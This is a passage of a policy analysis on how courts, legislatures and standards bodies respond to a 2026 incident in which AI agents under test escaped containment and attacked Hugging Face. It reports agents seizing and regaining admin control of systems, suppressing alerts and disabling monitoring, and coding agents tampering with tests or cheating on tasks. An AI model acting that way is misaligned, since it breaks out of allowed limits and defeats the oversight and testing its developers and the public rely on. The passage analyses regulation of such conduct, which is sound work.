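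California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, with too little monitoring, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. At a press conference, Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

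The suit relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other, an 1872 section of California's Civil Code, lets officials act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. Factory smoke and blocked roads are traditional examples.

The state does not name SB 53 among the laws under which it is suing. Bonta's opening allegations do not mention it, and neither do Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) or Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to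 follow the frameworks they publish.

The older laws probably suit the state better. They have no threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and they let a judge order a company to change what it does. SB 53 provides only fines for breaches of its safety duties, up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Fortune reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with one of its models. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The Midas Project accused OpenAI again in September, over a later model, and no penalty under SB 53 has become public.

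### What the subpoena produced

OpenAI admitted to the state's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The investigation's clearest achievement so far is that the state learned of more than 50 incidents the company had not disclosed.

The state got much less detail about what happened in the incidents. Bonta's lawyers accuse OpenAI of stonewalling. They say it answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that describe selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, a power to demand documents is weaker than it looks when the company can respond slowly and argue about every item. But this is one side's account, and companies often have legitimate reasons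 to dispute a subpoena's scope, such as protecting security details that could help other attackers.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that OpenAI had taken steps since July including publishing detailed reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a way to identify when agents act against instructions, and that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

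The argument that other labs have the same problem is a weak defence in court but a fair point about policy, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. In the two-lab game, penalising only one lab gives the market to the other. Bonta can sue more than one company, but so far the state has had the most material on OpenAI, partly because OpenAI published so much.

Boone reports, for example, that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Bonta would presumably reply that the case is about misleading the public, and that an honest company has less to fear. Both could be right, which is an argument for requiring companies to publish such reports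 instead of letting them choose whether to disclose.

### What a judge could order

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. The state also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the conduct.

For alignment, the order to abate matters most, and its content would depend on what the court finds. The opening allegations focus on containment and monitoring, which a judge can understand without deciding how to train a model. A court could require OpenAI to run its most dangerous tests on machines that cannot reach the internet, and to stop a test whenever agents seize control of a system, as they had by 5 July. Such an order would have prevented a lot of harm, but it would not have made the agents less inclined to cheat.

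Monitoring is harder to specify. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If a judge ordered OpenAI to watch every agent, another AI would probably do most of the watching, and the court would have to decide whether the monitoring AI was reliable.

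California courts have used nuisance law against manufacturers before. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, and other cities and counties joined. They won an order requiring three companies to pay to remove the hazard, on the ground that the companies had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The case is an encouraging precedent for Bonta, but it took 19 years to resolve.

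OpenAI released a major new model, Astra, before Bonta filed suit. On 19 July, before the release, agents running on an unreleased model had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI acknowledges that this model and Astra belong to the same family, but stresses that it trained them differently in the later stages. No US official had to approve Astra's release or check whether the difference in training was enough to prevent similar behavior.

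Regulators get results much faster when a company needs something from them. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities, including the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. After an investigation of about a year and a half, he did not oppose the plan and announced that the state had won concessions so that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). OpenAI could not wait the state out, as a defendant in a lawsuit can. But the attack on Hugging Face came less than nine months later, so a general promise to prioritise safety evidently did not settle what staff should do when an alert arrives during a test.

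### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a wider range of powers than any American state. It exercises them through its AI Office, and under the AI Act it can:

- demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose AI model;
- test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk;
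- ask for access to the model for these tests, including to its source code;
- require the developer to meet its duties or reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market.

In Europe, a developer that refuses a request for information, gives a misleading answer or blocks a test can be fined as much as a developer that breaks the main duties. On paper, this solves much of the problem Bonta complains of. An American company that answers a subpoena with blog posts will mostly face arguments in court about what else it must hand over, whereas in Europe a seriously incomplete answer is itself grounds for a fine.

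The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went to providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties, such as testing for risks and reporting incidents. The requests were therefore a check on compliance across a group of companies, not an investigation of OpenAI's agents.

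The requests were titled "Simple request for information." Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The Commission needs a formal decision to compel an answer. If the AI Office uses the term in the same way, it has started with the milder form of request. Mätzler found its approach "very cooperative" until August, but the requests suggest that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

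The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for businesses that build products on other companies' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. These may matter more than the requests, because a regulator can only ask about a problem if it suspects the problem exists. The visibility argument is strongest on that point. An engineer who saw agents take over a system on 5 July, for example, could have told the office what to ask for.

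The AI Office has 36 people to evaluate models, or about three for each of the roughly dozen companies that publish frontier safety frameworks. When METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI, the team needed six days on site and a great deal of help from AI to study a narrow set of questions about roughly one week of one incident. If the office assigned three people to each investigation, it could run 12 at once, but it would have no evaluators left to read the model reports that companies submit before every release.

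By early December, regulators had not used these powers to fine a company, order changes to a model or publish an evaluation. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and regulators normally request information before taking more forceful action. It is also still unclear whether the powers cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model that did most of the hacking.

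### What would breaking the rules cost?

As in the two-lab game, a fine deters a company only if the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The following figures are for a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, about the annual rate OpenAI said it reached at the end of 2025. The largest developers probably earn considerably more now.

| | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance | Expected fine at a 50% chance |
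|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, one violation** | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| **California's Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations, two defendants** | $400,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| **EU AI Act, 3 percent of turnover** | $600 million | $60 million | $300 million |

A company with that revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The European maximum is about 11 days' revenue.

Suppose the company expects a new model to raise its revenue by 10 percent, and a proper safety check would delay the release by a month. Skipping the check would gain the company about $167 million. Under SB 53, it would still profit if it were certain to pay the maximum fine for a violation. A court would have to find 167 separate violations for the fines to equal the gain. Under the EU's law, skipping the check is profitable only if the chance of a maximum fine is below about 28 percent.

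That 28 percent would be the same for a company of any size, because both the gain and the fine grow with revenue. SB 53's cap is fixed, so the state law deters less as a company grows. For a developer with revenue of $60 billion, the European maximum would be $1.8 billion and the Californian one would still be $1 million.

OpenAI's own figures allow a rough estimate of the chance of detection. It had disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents, so the public knew of at most a third. That share is only slightly above the break-even point, and it surely overstates a regulator's chances, because OpenAI chose to disclose these incidents. Regulators would also have to prove that an incident broke the law and then impose the maximum penalty, which the Commission would probably reserve for grave or lengthy violations.

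The $400,000 for unfair competition is based on counting each loss of control as one violation, but a court could count differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, because it counted each brochure or other communication as a violation. If a court did the same with every misleading assurance to a Californian customer, OpenAI's penalty could be far larger, although Bonta would have to prove that the statements were likely to mislead people.

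Orders may deter companies more than fines do. If a judge or the Commission delayed one release by a month, the company in this example would lose the $167 million it had hoped to gain by skipping the check. The official would not have to guess the right size of fine, and the company could not simply pay to go ahead.

### Did the law change anything inside the companies?

Much of companies' response to the law has been paperwork. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate frameworks to meet their legal duties, and developers prepared documents for the EU. OpenAI also admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators, after keeping most of them out of its public statements. None of this is known to have changed how a model was trained.

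OpenAI made its first large operational changes before any regulator is known to have acted. It stopped the hacking evaluation on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. The attorneys general did not demand that it stop such evaluations until 3 August. News coverage cannot explain the first steps either, because OpenAI took them the day before its announcement. Its staff had just discovered that their agents were attacking other companies, and that alone was sufficient reason to stop the test.

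The law may still have had some influence in those days. OpenAI reports that outside lawyers were central to its response and that it hired experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist them. American companies commonly have their lawyers hire the investigators after a breach, partly because this can keep the findings confidential in a later lawsuit. The prospect of a lawsuit can therefore make a company investigate more thoroughly but tell outsiders less.

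From August onward, the effects of legal pressure are very hard to separate from those of publicity. OpenAI paused frontier training that month. It also began to monitor its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions more closely, Fortune reported. By then it faced hostile headlines, a joint letter from 15 state attorneys general, questions from Congress, worried employees, and evidence from its own tests that the next model might be more dangerous. Any one of these could have been enough to prompt the changes, and OpenAI's executives themselves may not know which one did.

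Anthropic offers a partial comparison, since no regulator is known to have asked for the July search that uncovered break-ins by its own models. Publicity about a rival, or concern that the same thing had happened at Anthropic, seems the likelier cause. But legal risk may also have played a part, since Anthropic's lawyers could have concluded that a company looks better in court if it finds its own incidents first.

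The incidents that OpenAI did not disclose would be better evidence. No journalist was asking about them, and no regulator knew of them until OpenAI gave the state its count. If the company changed its training or tests after those incidents, it did so without outside pressure over them, which would be evidence for self-governance. If it made no changes until Hugging Face went public, then outside pressure prompted the changes. The records that would show which happened are among those Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding.

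## What limits the laws a legislature can pass and apply?

Politics is the most obvious limit on what legislation can do about alignment. In 2024, California's legislature passed an AI bill far stricter than the state's AI law, SB 53, but the governor vetoed it. The state is suing OpenAI under an 1872 nuisance statute and a consumer law, and SB 53 would have given it far fewer legal options. Legislatures also share power with other governments, have trouble applying their laws to developers abroad, and work more slowly than the companies they regulate.

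### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 concerned "critical harm," meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or comparably serious harm.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | No release or internal use, except training and testing, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the developer describes how it decides |
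| **Shutdown** | The developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No such duty |
| **Outside audit** | Every year from 2026 | None |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The ban on unreasonable risk was the most important thing California gave up. It would have let a court overrule a developer's judgment that its model was safe enough to use, even inside the company. Penalties would also have been much larger. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, a first violation could have cost $50 million, though only if it had harmed someone or threatened public safety.

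When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and exempts developers with lower revenue from most of its duties, so his stated objection can't fully explain the veto. OpenAI, Google, Meta and prominent investors opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

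### Votes and money in Washington

Congress has come closer to stopping states from regulating AI than to regulating it itself. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis against. The vote suggests that few senators wanted to defend a ban on state laws with no federal law in their place. It exaggerates their support for state regulation, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

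Supporters tried again that winter through the annual defense bill. Belanger (2025) reported in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* that opposition from other Republicans helped defeat the attempt. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

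AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on politics. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to help candidates who favor light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Trying to prevent a law can evidently cost much less than obeying it. The developer with $20 billion in revenue described earlier would gain about $167 million by skipping one month-long safety check, more than Leading the Future raised all year.

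AI became an issue in the November 2026 elections despite the money spent to keep it out. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes candidates from both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. None of these issues is alignment, so a Congress elected on them could pass several AI laws without affecting how anyone trains a frontier model.

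### What the new Congress can do without the president

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. By the law firm's count, they will have 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least five Republicans would have to vote with them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators would have to join them.

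Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and Roll Call reported that in September he called the danger from AI a "hoax." He might still accept a mild law, since the accord he signed two weeks later raises the possibility of writing its terms into law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the veto threat as a chance to get light-touch rather than heavy-handed regulation.

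Congressional committees don't need the president's signature to issue subpoenas. WilmerHale expects committees to ask companies how they test models before release, decide how to use them and monitor them afterwards. The answers could give lawmakers some of the information they lack. But a committee cannot order a developer to retrain a model. If a company defies a subpoena, the committee must either sue, which may take a long time, or ask the Justice Department to prosecute, so an unsympathetic administration can weaken this power.

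The inquiries could also affect self-governance. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that their commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Companies that follow this advice may make fewer promises and keep more of those they make.

### Do strict rules protect the biggest companies?

Critics of strict regulation argue that it entrenches the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions in revenue, while a start-up may have to give up. Privacy law provides some evidence for this. When the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, websites quickly cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 percent. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that the market for those suppliers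 became 17 percent more concentrated and that Google's share grew.

The argument is weaker for a law limited to frontier AI, where new companies already need enormous sums. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, puts its lighter duties on anyone who trains a frontier model and adds more as companies grow. A "large" developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. If an audit and its paperwork cost $10 million, that would be 1 percent of that minimum. The bill's heaviest duties apply to roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

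Incumbents can still benefit from a law that requires only what they already do, because they avoid new costs and can tell customers that the government approves of their methods. This supports making the rules stricter as much as it supports having no rules.

### Should one federal law replace the state laws?

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, which is called preemption. Congress can also set minimum federal standards and let states add stricter rules.

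There is a good case for a single national rule. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily align the model one way for Californians and another way for Texans. If states disagree, the strictest one may in effect decide for the whole country. Unlike California, the federal government also has intelligence agencies and can negotiate with China. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that industry groups want one set of disclosure rules instead of several.

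Conflict between state laws on frontier AI safety is still mostly hypothetical, however. New York copied much of California's law almost word for word. And if states had waited for Congress, the United States would have had no frontier AI law by the end of 2026.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove that part, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preempting state AI laws would need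 support from both parties even with the whole federal government involved.

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Some news reports gave the new bill the draft's three-year limit, but the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no end date. It would displace fewer state laws, permanently. States could no longer impose new duties on developers in three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk or safety incidents:

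- disclosure to the public or officials;
- outside audits and verification;
- incident reports.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, decide which AI systems their own agencies buy, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. California's suit against OpenAI could therefore probably continue, since nuisance and unfair competition laws don't single out AI developers.

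The federal duties would be stronger than California's in several ways. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would almost certainly have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours and undergo annual outside audits, and the largest would also need continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator. Fines could reach $1 million per day of violation. The developer that gains $167 million by skipping a month's check would still come out ahead, since 30 days of fines would total at most $30 million.

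Defying an emergency order would bring a larger fine. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A company that ignored the order for 30 days could owe $300 million, and anyone who willfully broke it could face up to ten years in prison. The power is narrow because a catastrophic risk must meet the same threshold of deaths or damage as in SB 53, and an agent that edits its tests falls far below that. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

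*Congress moves at tech pace* identifies three weaknesses. Nothing in the bill makes its ban on state rules depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the disclosure rules, for example as a violation of free speech, the ban could remain with nothing in their place. The bill also gives officials no power to demand documents during an investigation, and it drops the June draft's protections for whistleblowers.

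Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the preemption section has no such delay, so California might be unable to enforce its framework rules for up to a year before the federal ones applied. Congress could easily close this gap by letting each state law lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked Senate leaders for a strong federal floor that states could build on. In November, Trahan proposed revising her bill along these lines. The revisions would leave stronger state laws in place, let officials order developers to correct faults, and assign evaluators to companies. They answer the main objection to the bill but give up the single national rulebook that attracted industry to preemption.

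### Rival bills in Congress

Other members of Congress have proposed more direct intervention. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to have the authority to order shutdowns. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control.

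On 19 November two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs and Don Beyer had proposed a disclosure law in March that would leave the details to the Federal Trade Commission. An outline can help its sponsors find allies, but its effect on developers will depend on the definitions and penalties in the eventual bill.

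The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Officials would not have to certify that a superintelligent system is aligned, because nobody could legally build one. They would still have to recognize a precursor inside a private laboratory, so they would need at least as much access as under the milder bills. The ban also seems the least likely of these proposals to survive a veto.

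### Reaching developers abroad

A country can regulate a foreign developer by setting conditions for selling there. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and foreign developers must generally appoint a representative in the EU. A developer will comply if its European sales are worth more than the cost of complying. It may then follow the same rules elsewhere, because training a second model is expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect.

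The effect should be stronger for alignment rules than for some other AI rules. A company can easily add a filter for European users only, but giving the same model different tendencies in each country is hard. A law that changes the reward used in training therefore affects customers everywhere.

American states can use market access as well. California banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, although it produces hardly any pork. Farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or stop selling to a state that eats about 13 percent of the country's pork. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023.

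Some companies stay out of a market because of its laws. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. Europeans lost access to the models, which left the EU without a means of influencing how Meta trained them. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the weights of its main model were already free to download, so people in Italy could still run copies.

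Open-weight models are difficult to regulate even within a country's own borders. A government can fine the original publisher or tell a website to remove the files, but it can't find every copy. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by extending an emergency order to modified versions of a model, but the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It probably wouldn't bind a stranger who downloaded the weights and retrained them alone. Rules for open models therefore have to take effect before the weights are published.

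A foreign developer that uses its best model only internally may lose nothing from market restrictions. A government could deny it chips or negotiate with its home country, but a product-safety law would have little effect.

Part of House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning about China deserves to be taken seriously, since American restrictions would leave most Chinese development untouched. But a law that requires short checks need not eliminate American developers' lead. Suppose they are six months ahead and a law delays every release by one month. If they keep working on the next model during each check, the delays don't accumulate, and they remain five months ahead. If the law also stops them from using the new model to build its successor, each check slows the next model too, and the lead could disappear after several releases. How much a safety law would hurt American competitiveness thus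 depends heavily on how it regulates internal use, which is also where it could do the most for alignment.

### Two years for a law, a month for a model

| Law | First introduced | Main duties apply | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, from SB 1047 to SB 53** | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |

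The Commission had to wait another year for its power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

AI companies move much faster than legislatures. In the three months between Newsom signing SB 53 and the law taking effect, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, 29 days apart. By the following September, OpenAI had reached GPT-6 Astra.

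Comparing dates makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because companies choose their own version numbers and some updates are small. A duty to report loss of control applies equally to GPT-5.1 and GPT-6. Laws become outdated when they depend on a particular kind of technology. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. Legislators then had to add new duties while still negotiating the rest of the law.

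Drafting a bill can take less time than passing it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors turned a 269-page draft into a revised bill in seven weeks. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. To pass it, members had to agree on preemption and find a majority, and better technical knowledge would not have achieved either.

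A legislature can reduce the delay by setting the goal and the penalties in a statute and letting an agency write the details. In the United States, the agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the important ones and issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. The agency can change the rule later by repeating those steps, without another vote in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would require a review every year. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment of one of the largest developers at any time.

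Legal deadlines don't guarantee that agencies will write rules quickly. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that US workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years to write on average, and one took 19. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies fill gaps in statutes. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress needs to state clearly what it is delegating.

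Congress can also delegate too little authority. The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

Delegation also depends on who runs the agency. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill provides no money for the office. Even if Congress passed the law over a veto, a president who opposed regulation could leave the post to someone who wrote weak rules or wrote them late.

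## Can a technical standard say what counts as an aligned model?

A legislature can also leave the details to people outside government by relying on a technical standard, a document in which specialists agree on how to make, test or manage something. Companies usually follow standards voluntarily until a law or a court gives them a stronger reason.

### From a choking test to the AI Act

EU law sets a general duty that toys for children under three must not have parts small enough to choke on, and a European standard supplies the test. The test uses a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, and a toy fails if any loose part fits entirely inside. A manufacturer that meets the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its toys as meeting the legal duty unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but then it must prove by other means that its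 toys are safe.

Article 40 of the EU AI Act (2024) also gives developers of general-purpose models a presumption of compliance if they follow a harmonised standard, which is one that a European standards body wrote at the Commission's request and that the EU has listed in its official journal. The presumption applies only to the duties the standard covers, so following a standard on documentation would not protect a company that had failed to reduce a risk. Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. Developers may use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it carries no formal presumption.

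American law gives standards less force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but a company that incorporates very little could comply by saying so. A 2025 Texas law can protect a company that discovers its own violation if the company substantially follows the federal government's guidance on AI risk. In an ordinary negligence case, following industry practice helps a defendant but does not prove that it took reasonable care. In the classic example, the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

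The more a standard protects developers who meet it, the more it matters whether it tests the right thing. If a European developer's misaligned model passed a poor alignment test, the developer would be in a stronger position against the Commission than if no test had existed.

### Who writes AI standards

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, lead the drafting of standards for the AI Act, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The Commission asked them to cover ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and accuracy, by April 2025, but they missed that date. In October 2025, the first of their drafts reached public consultation, covering quality management, and they shortened their procedures in the hope of finishing the main texts by the end of 2026. The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the duties that the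 standards were meant to explain. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, will now apply in December 2027 and August 2028.

Those standards would settle little about frontier models even if they were finished, because the Commission requested them for high-risk systems. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, so their developers cannot gain a presumption of conformity by following one.

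Companies do a large share of the work on European AI standards. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. Of these, 55 percent came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. These figures don't show who shaped which clause, but the meetings go on for years, and a technology company can more easily pay someone to attend than a charity can.

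The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also relies on experts who are nominated by national bodies and usually paid by their employers. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage AI. Auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

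In the United States, government staff draft the documents and companies comment on them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests leading models and writes guidance. In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide to benchmark tests of language models, and in February CAISI announced an initiative on standards for AI agents.

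The EU's Code of Practice had the most independent drafters. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, led the work, including Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The drafters finished in just over nine months, whereas ISO expects a typical standard to take about three years.

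Whoever drafts a standard has to make some choices that are not technical. Stanford HAI warned in 2023 that turning a term such as "dangerous capabilities" into a rule is neither self-evident nor value-neutral, and sometimes not feasible. Whether a standard should let a coding agent cheat once in 100 runs or once in 10,000 depends partly on how much harm people will accept for a useful product. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and those who work for a developer have a stake in the answer.

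### Testing the company or testing the model

A process standard lists the steps a company must take, such as running tests, keeping records and naming someone to approve each release. An outcome standard sets a result the product must achieve, as the choking test does. For the coding agent described earlier, which tampers with its tests in 4 percent of runs, a process standard might require the developer to look for tampering and document what it finds. The developer could do both and still ship the agent. The agent would fail an outcome standard that capped tampering at 1 percent.

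The existing texts are almost entirely about process:

| | What a company does | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Sets objectives for its use of AI, assesses risks and audits itself | The company |
| **NIST framework** | Follows voluntary advice on finding, measuring and managing risks | The company |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Assesses four named risks, judges whether they are acceptable and reports to the AI Office | The company, though the Commission can object |
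| **SB 53** | Publishes a safety framework and follows it | The company |

None of these standards sets a maximum rate at which a model may deceive its users or evade its instructions. Anthropic already had its ISO certificate when its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The auditors had not necessarily made a mistake, because they had certified the company's management, not its models' behavior. Companies have not always set themselves an alignment target either. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Anthropic's roadmap of priority safety goals included none for alignment.

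Process standards have the advantage that they can apply to models nobody has built yet and require things a company knows how to do. Drafters also had little choice but to write them, because they had no agreed measure of alignment to put in an outcome standard.

### Could officials measure cheating?

Gray Swan, a security startup, already measures one part of alignment. It ranks 20 models by how often they take a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent of attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com. A customer can understand that difference without reading a safety framework. Qiao and colleagues want governments to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable,"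 and a public cheating rate is at least comparable and interpretable.

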